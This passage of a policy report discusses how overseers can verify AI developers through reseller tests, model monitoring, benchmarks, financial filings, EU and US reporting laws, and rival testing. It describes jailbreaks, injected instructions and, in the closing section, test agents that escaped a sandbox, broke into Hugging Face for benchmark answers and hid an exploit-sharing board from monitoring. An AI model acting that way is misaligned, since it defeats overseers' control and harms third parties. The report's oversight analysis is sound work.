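For a closed model, the tester has to use the developer's own API as the reference. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 relays, which are resellers that pass customers' requests on to a model. It used factual questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price gave answers that differed from the official ones for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, and the sample was not random, so the link with price is plausible but unproven. In a retest of 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had switched between matching the official answers and differing from them.

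Four of the relays also returned instructions to use a tool even though the request had switched tools off. If a hospital's software acted on such an instruction, an agent could delete a file through no fault of the model's developer. An overseer who receives a complaint about GPT-6 Astra should therefore ask where the customer bought access, then repeat the test through OpenAI's own API.

An accusation that a reseller has substituted another model also needs careful wording, because unusual answers alone could come from a different system prompt. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which identified 17 unofficial resellers, reports evidence of substitution only where the answers match a specific other model.

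### Watching a model over time

Comparing a reseller's answers with those from the official API can expose a dishonest reseller, but it can't show that a developer has changed its own model. To detect that, the tester needs answers saved from before the change. The cheapest method is to send the same tiny request repeatedly.

In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the log probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. Even a slight change to the model shifts these values. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks costs 14 cents. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, supplied log probabilities.

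Frequent checks produce many false alarms unless the tester raises the threshold. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms per endpoint over the 8,760 hours in a year. The researchers counted a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses a running total of evidence, which lets the tester look at any time without inflating the error rate.

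A later method needs only the text of the answers. Chauvin and colleagues searched for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. A small change to the model makes it give one of those words every time. In 2026 they reported eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints over 23 days. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected customers of one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

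Most of the other changes remain unexplained. When the researchers asked providers about suspected changes in 2025, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. An unexplained change could be a safety fix, a software update or a cheaper model, but it is still a good reason for an overseer to rerun earlier tests. A regulator with legal powers could also demand the explanations that these companies did not give academics.

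### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the hospital's agent completes 3,000 test tasks without deleting anything it should keep. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 0.1%. An agent with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Dividing three by the number of clean tasks gives approximately the same bound.

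For a widely used model, 0.1% is not very reassuring.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,000,000 | 1,000 |

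A failure that happens once in a million uses will almost certainly not appear in a tester's 10,000 trials, but it will occur about a thousand times in a billion uses by the public. Complaints and incident reports are therefore more likely than tests to give the first warning of such failures.

DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro in spring 2026, so the answers from three million trials would cost about $5,200 at 500 tokens each. Scoring them is harder. A person who spent a minute on each answer would need 50,000 hours. An automatic checker that wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand would raise about 3,000 false alarms, and the tester would have to find perhaps three real failures among them.

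Pooling can also make a result look stronger than it is. Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 answers for harmful code that relays might have inserted, and confirmed no cases. The shortcut gives an upper bound of 0.09% on the rate of such code across the whole collection. But if the answers were spread evenly over 20 relays, each contributed only about 167, and the bound for any one relay is about 1.8%.

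All these bounds hold only if the test tasks resemble real use. They are little help in estimating the risk from attackers, who look for the rare prompt that works and then use it repeatedly. A tester who is worried about misuse should search for such prompts as an attacker would, and report how much effort it took.

### A government test: DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose the benchmarks in advance, and two were held-out tests, which DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on. The table gives seven of the results in NIST's report, with two American models for comparison.

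| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting software in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
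| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |

CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing. The method assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)), then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

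CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had matched models only about two months old. Most of the discrepancy comes from the top three rows of the table, where V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points. On the other six benchmarks, the gap is never more than seven points. DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro on material resembling the public tests, or the model may be weaker at the skills tested in those three rows. The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The estimated lag would also have been shorter than eight months with a different mix of tests.

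The test depended on the model's weights being public. CAISI ran them on rented computers, so it did not need DeepSeek's permission and DeepSeek could not alter the model during the test. It could also use unpublished questions without sending them to the company. To check its set-up, it reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond. Other researchers can download the same weights and repeat the public benchmarks, but they cannot yet check PortBench. None of this tests DeepSeek's own app, which may have different instructions and filters.

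CAISI had tested safeguards as well as ability in an earlier study of three DeepSeek and four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. The announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". Because a government that wants its own industry to win has an interest in such results, it is especially useful that others can repeat the tests.

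### Is outside access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and others, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a customer's access. An auditor who sees only outputs has fewer ways to find failures than one who can examine or retrain the model, and will struggle to trace a failure to its cause. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, calls assessments based on public products and information "valuable but insufficient". It adds that outsiders often can't tell whether a result generalises or whether a company has held back unfavourable findings.

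Results since 2024 support much of this argument. Tests that used only text revealed altered Llama models and unreliable resellers, but could not explain the differences. The more sensitive tests required additional information, such as weights or log probabilities, which the developer of a closed model can refuse to supply. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Black-box tests are much better at refuting a claim than at proving a model safe. If a developer claims that its model refuses requests for malware, a tester can disprove the claim with a few repeatable counterexamples, but thousands of refusals would not establish that the safeguards hold against a more skilful attacker. Brundage and colleagues plan for auditors to have inside access, but they would also keep testing from outside, because automated checks of an API can reveal when an earlier audit is out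 of date.

### Permission to test and report

Testing safeguards properly means trying to get round them, which developers' terms of service commonly forbid. A researcher who does this in good faith may lose the account needed to finish the work, and may worry about being sued. Using an open-weight model removes the risk of losing an account, though its licence can still impose conditions.

Longpre and others propose in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that researchers use a standard form to report flaws, that developers run disclosure programmes that protect good-faith testers from legal action, and that the industry share reports. Sharing matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

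Such protection was still largely a proposal in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues called on policymakers and developers to create "targeted safe harbors". They would limit protection to testers who follow established good practice, and they want to avoid gaps in liability for harm. These conditions are sensible, since a malicious hacker could otherwise gain protection by claiming to be a researcher. Until a developer or a legislature adopts something similar, testers without a specific agreement depend on the developer's tolerance.

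Developers can also obstruct a test without threatening anyone. According to Chauvin and colleagues, whose monitoring method requires requesting only one token of output, OpenAI began to require at least 16 from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter on 24 September 2025. OpenAI may have had an unrelated reason, and its own API still accepted the shorter requests. But researchers had no right to keep making those requests on OpenRouter, and a regulator that relies on their monitoring could lose it suddenly.

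Testers sometimes limit what they disclose, too. Wu and colleagues anonymise their published results, and *Real Money, Fake Models* identifies the resellers it tested only by letters. This avoids accusing a company on statistical evidence alone, but customers can't tell which services to avoid. A confidential report to a regulator could include the names, along with the prompts, dates, settings and failure counts needed to repeat the test.

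## Reading market and competitor signals

Developers publish release dates, prices, test scores and customer numbers to win business and investment. An overseer can collect these figures without running a test or waiting for a complaint. However, drawing a conclusion from any of them requires an assumption that is often doubtful.

### Release dates and prices

A release date shows that a developer had a certain capability by then, but not when it first had it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both companies therefore had models of this strength by early September. An overseer can't reliably infer that they reached that level at the same time, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and may hurry or delay a launch because of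 a rival's plans.

A model's price is a clue to its size only if the price follows the cost of running the model, which is generally higher for larger models. OpenAI priced Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Willison noticed that Anthropic charges exactly the same for Fable 5 and 5.1. Two companies with different models and hardware are unlikely to have identical costs, so OpenAI probably matched Anthropic's price.

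Prices are more useful to an overseer for judging who can afford to misuse a model. A scammer generating a million messages of 500 tokens each would pay about $25,000 for Astra's output, or about $1,700 at the price DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro in the spring. This assumes the scammer pays the list price and does not use stolen accounts.

### One model, two scores

On the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs AI tests, published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. Both scores were for the same model, and only the harness differed. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember from one move to the next.

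With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, using features that OpenAI had designed. Here are some of the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
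|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores are each the best result for their harness, so they come from different effort settings. At the "high" setting alone, the gap is 45 points. Price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. Astra's token prices were the same throughout, but the most expensive run cost nearly three times as much as the cheapest.

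Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and that the site's own launch coverage made the same mistake. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes rerunning the test on Sol in July with the company's own harness, which retained the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but it also knew which settings mattered, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its complaint. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

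An overseer comparing developers should use the Standard score, because every model is tested under the same conditions. An overseer worried about misuse should pay more attention to the higher score, since a determined user will choose whatever set-up works best. A low score shows only that a model failed with one harness. Even a score of 99.9% is evidence of hacking or research ability only if skill at the games carries over to real work, which often lacks their fixed rules and goals.

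### Revenue in the press and in the accounts

Revenue can help an overseer estimate how heavily people use a model. The figure that reaches the press is usually a run rate, which takes a recent period and assumes that the whole year will look the same:

annual run rate = 12 × revenue in the latest month

A company that took in $5 billion in July would have a run rate of $60 billion, even if it had earned far less over the previous twelve months. But run rate has no standard definition. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that companies usually annualise revenue but sometimes annualise bookings, which are orders customers have placed.

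OpenAI's reported revenue illustrates the difficulty. On 13 August 2026, The Business Times put the company's run rate above $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put its "annual recurring revenue" near $70 billion. Revenue might have grown by about three-quarters in under seven weeks, but the sources may also have counted different things or used figures from different dates. Outsiders can't tell which from the reports, so an overseer should not estimate use from the apparent growth.

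Press figures for Anthropic's revenue can be compared with its accounts, because the company filed an S-1 share prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* had warned that a run rate can make a company's growth look better than it is. Reuters put Anthropic's run rate at $65 billion at the end of July, which implies about $16.3 billion a quarter. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, so the press figure was about right.

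Press reports were less accurate on profit than on revenue. Augment relays a projection of $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit for the second quarter. The S-1 gave $11.56 billion and $974 million, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Actual revenue was 6% above the projection, and actual profit was 74% above it. Profit here is a small difference between revenue and costs, so a modest error in either can change it greatly.

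Even accurate revenue figures may not be comparable between companies. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20. Anthropic could record $100 of revenue (gross accounting) or $80 (net accounting). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* says that Anthropic uses gross accounting, which raises its headline revenue relative to competitors that use net accounting. An overseer who ranked developers by reported revenue could therefore put them in the wrong order.

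### What a securities filing adds

An S-1 is better evidence than a leak because a company is liable to investors for false statements in its prospectus. But the interim figures in an S-1 are normally unaudited, and the headline numbers need careful reading. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Of this, $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment that reflected the company's rising value. The operating loss was only $693 million, according to The Register's account in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Someone who saw only the net loss might wrongly conclude that Anthropic was desperate for cash and likely to skimp on safety.

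The S-1 also helps fill a gap in public complaints, since businesses rarely post about failures. Kahawatungu reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. If paying customers also use Claude in their operations, an overseer can infer that many more companies now rely on it. The count does not show how many of these customers are hospitals or banks, or what they have let the model control.

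Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal. This is strong evidence that the company expects to run or train much more AI. But the total does not show how much of the computing will serve customers rather than training and internal research, which an overseer would especially like to know.

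Filings by investors and suppliers can reveal information about a developer that has not yet filed its own. AllMind quotes a quarterly report in which Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion, months before Anthropic's accounts became public. That figure reflects the price investors paid in a funding round and does not directly measure how many people use Claude.

These documents are less useful as a warning because they become public late. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The SEC could read the draft almost five months before anyone else, but its job is to protect investors, and an AI regulator would have needed another way to see the figures.

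### When a user count triggers the law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines, requires a search engine to publish its average number of monthly active recipients (users) in the EU at least every six months. If it has 45 million or more, the European Commission can designate it a "very large online search engine", which brings stricter duties.

OpenAI has published these figures for ChatGPT's search feature:

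| Six months ending | Average monthly recipients in the EU | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | Nothing; below the threshold |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | Began assessing whether the DSA applied |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | Designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | Designation remains; new duties apply by January 2027 |

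OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure, and the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the date of the designation. Search Engine Land reported the first figure and an earlier one of 11.2 million.

About ten months passed between OpenAI's publication of the 120.4 million figure and the designation, because the Commission first had to decide whether ChatGPT was a search engine. In autumn 2025 a Commission spokesman said that language models needed "case-by-case" analysis, according to GDN Online. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that a service that writes an answer should count as a search engine even if it does not return a list of links. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission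 was still deciding in April.

The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, like Grok. Two equally popular chatbots could therefore face different rules if only one is built into a social network.

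Lawyers and journalists disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) reads it as covering only the part that retrieves information. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) finds that the decision does not seem to separate the product's functions, and argues that the chat function may be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If Stan is right, a conversation about self-harm in which ChatGPT never searches the web would fall outside the new duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine's legal argument is plausible, but the Commission has not settled the point.

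The new duties should produce better evidence than the user count that triggered them. OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks, pay for an independent audit every year and give data to regulators. Approved researchers will be able to request data to study those risks. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* adds that fines can reach 6% of global revenue and the Commission can revoke a designation if a service stays below the threshold for a year.

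User counts also depend on who does the counting. The adult website Stripchat reported about 31 million monthly EU recipients in 2023 after removing 49% of its visitors because they had viewed only one page. The Commission refused the deduction because it thought the visitor data already excluded such people, and arrived at about 62 million. The EU's General Court upheld the designation on 14 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). The court held that the Commission can reject a company's figure if it gives sufficient reasons, even though EU law prescribes no counting method. The company can still appeal.

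An overseer can reasonably use OpenAI's figure as a rough measure of exposure, although OpenAI warns readers not to use it for any purpose except DSA compliance. A fault that struck one search user in a million each month would affect about 186 people in the EU. The figure leaves out people who chat but don't search, customers of other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, and people affected by a system they never use. A user threshold would also miss a very capable model that only ten companies can access.

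### Rivals as testers

Competitors know how language models fail and have the staff to test them well. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's released models for misalignment, using some of its own tests. Both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and published their results in late August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in simulated situations that gave a model the chance to help with misuse, flatter a user or resist oversight. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse, such as requests for help making drugs or weapons. Every model from both companies except o3 showed some sycophancy. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models.

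OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreak tests. On factual questions designed to provoke errors, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and gave more false answers. Neither company's models were better on every test, and which ones a customer prefers might depend on whether a wrong answer or a refusal would do more damage.

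Each company had an interest in making its rival look worse. A company's tests may also suit its own models, because its researchers have spent months finding and fixing the failures those tests detect. Anthropic had little reason to praise o3 falsely, so its praise for that model is more convincing than its criticism of GPT-4o. An overseer can still use the criticism by repeating the test or asking an independent institute to do so.

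The exercise required both companies' cooperation and covered only models already on sale. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which the exercise had not covered. A company can also abruptly cut off a competitor's access to its models. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, although Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

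### Accusations and safety claims

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation (training one model on another's answers). It claimed they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month.

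Anthropic was well placed to notice such copying, since it could see the accounts, requests and IP addresses. It also had a commercial reason to discredit cheaper competitors, and it used the episode to argue for American controls on chip exports. Outsiders can't check the 16 million exchanges because the logs belong to Anthropic.

An overseer should treat an accusation like this as a lead. It identifies particular companies, accounts and dates, so a regulator with the power to demand documents would know what to request from both sides. If Anthropic can connect thousands of accounts to three companies, it keeps detailed records of how people use Claude, and a regulator could ask for those records when investigating other kinds of misuse.

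Companies also invite comparison through the safety claims they make at launch. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model" and reported results from a new test inspired by the Hugging Face break-in. The test measures whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%. This suggests an improvement over OpenAI's previous model but does not show how Astra compares with Claude or Gemini. An overseer would also want to know the number of attempts, since no failures in 100 attempts would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. A rival that could run the same test would have the skill and motive to find any cases where Astra exceeds its scope.

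### Does competition make developers more open?

Competition can put pressure on developers when customers can see a fault and leave. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often improve their systems once problems become visible, and OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update fits this pattern. The need for capital can also force disclosure. To raise $81.3 billion from the public in November 2026, Anthropic had to publish accounts it had previously kept private.

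There is also good evidence that competition encourages secrecy. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training methods from its 2023 technical report, citing both competition and safety. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led study that rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the criteria and companies changed between editions, so part of the fall may be due to those changes. Still, a crowded market had not produced steadily greater openness.

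Kwon and Casper identify a stronger reason for secrecy, which is that a company may gain more by using its best system to speed up its own research than by selling it. Anthropic's prospectus gives this some support. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the document, describes the core business plan as having AI help build better AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company that believes this has little reason to tell competitors how well the work is going.

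On balance, competition makes developers more open about things that buyers and investors can compare, such as prices, test scores and revenue. It gives them much less reason to disclose failures in internal systems, because customers can't switch to a competitor over a failure they don't know about.

Competition also affects how much an overseer should trust a promise to slow down. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would pace its training and releases and "not bend to either business or political pressure". Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company but would not slow the frontier on its own. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would delay an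 unsafe model but would not hold back merely to slow the industry. An overseer could learn more from what Anthropic does when a rival releases a stronger model and Anthropic's own is not yet ready.

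## Reports that developers must publish or file

Anthropic published its financial accounts because it wanted to sell shares. The AI laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois require safety documents from developers whether or not they need investors. Developers must publish some of these documents and file others only with an authority.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls the approach that California's SB 53 relies on "trust but verify." Developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check the claims. An overseer therefore needs to know which claims a developer has to make, to whom, and how soon after something goes wrong.

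### What the public can read

The main public document in California is the frontier AI framework, in which a developer explains how it manages catastrophic risks. Only large frontier developers have to publish one, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives thresholds of computing power and revenue that match New York's. The framework must state the developer's risk thresholds and safeguards, and the developer must review it at least once a year.

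Every frontier developer in California must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A developer can put most of this in a system card, the document in which it reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. New York and Illinois will require similar publications once their laws take effect.

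The EU requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train a model, a requirement that the American laws do not emphasise. More than 30 companies had not published one by late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The summaries mainly help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. They could also help a tester judge whether a model was trained on material resembling a public benchmark, although they are unlikely to identify individual questions.

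### What only an authority receives

Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a model report, which explains why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. The report can contain details that a company would leave out of a public system card, such as how an attacker might get past a safeguard. Researchers outside the Office cannot normally check it.

Incident reports are also mostly confidential. SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, so a journalist cannot obtain one by asking the state. The exemption also covers whistleblowers' reports and developers' assessments of the risks from internal use. Confidentiality may encourage a company to be frank, but it prevents outside experts from noticing errors in its account.

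The laws set different deadlines for these reports. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* lists those for the Code of Practice, and Counsel Stack's copy of the statute gives California's. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the deadline for New York and Illinois.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
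| EU Code of Practice | Cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency |
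| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state |

Under California's statute, a developer ordinarily has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If a developer takes two months to discover that its model has injured someone, it still has another 15 days to tell the state. An analysis by the California Assembly instead describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident.

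The reports also differ in content. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says the American laws require little more than the date and a short summary. An overseer who received only that could not tell whether a model had defeated a strong safeguard or faced no effective one. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires more. A provider must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about a serious incident, along with possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

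### Checking one document against another

A safety framework contains conditional promises, such as "if a model reaches level X, we will put safeguard Y in place before releasing it". The system card should show whether a released model reached X and whether the developer had put Y in place. An outsider can therefore find good evidence of a broken promise without testing the model or speaking to anyone at the company.

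The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made such a comparison in February 2026, after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In the model's system card, OpenAI treated it as "High" in cybersecurity, a level defined in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model at that level, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. If so, OpenAI had broken SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect.

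OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law. The California attorney general's office, which enforces SB 53, would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

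The Midas Project was therefore right about the rating, which OpenAI had published. The group's conclusion that OpenAI broke the framework depends on whether the promise already included the extra condition about autonomy and, if so, whether the model met that condition. Outsiders could argue about the wording from the published text, but they had much less evidence about the model's autonomy because OpenAI had run the relevant tests.

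SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. According to WSGR Data Advisor, it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks, because they can more easily argue that their reading of a vague framework was reasonable. The maximum penalty, which O'Melveny gives as $1 million per violation, is also small for the largest companies. OpenAI would take in that much revenue in about 13 minutes at the $40 billion annual run rate reported in August.

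These comparisons are still worth making because they take little effort and anyone can repeat them. They work best with promises that include a measurable trigger and a specific safeguard. They cannot reveal an incident that the developer has left out of all its documents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began with OpenAI testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have had no internet access.

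The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the sandbox and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the benchmark's answers, apparently without being told to. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and found that its other customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

OpenAI had earlier warnings, which two of its employees described at the Black Hat security conference in August. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written by Küsters for the Centre for European Policy (CEP), a German think tank, summarises their talk. Agents in separate test runs had turned an internal tool for distributing software into a shared message board, where they posted working exploits for one another. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch this. Staff found the board about two months later,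 while investigating an outage caused by unusually heavy traffic. They reset it and fixed the flaws that had allowed it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The agents resumed sharing exploits, which eventually led to the Hugging Face incident.

The message board was a near miss, a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. No outside authority appears to have heard about it before the break-in. The public learned about the breach in stages:

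| Date in 2026 | Event or disclosure |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The attack begins during OpenAI's evaluation, according to Hardwareluxx; OpenAI's own technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that it has detected a breach and that an autonomous AI agent carried it out |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
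| 31 July | European Commission officials confirm that OpenAI has briefed them |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the attack at Black Hat |
| 10 August | A California official says the breach did not have to be reported to the state |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish a separate investigation |

According to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission of the incidents "before they become public". Anthropic had found similar break-ins by its own models. In OpenAI's case, "public" must refer to its own announcement on 21 July, because Hugging Face had disclosed the breach four days before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible.

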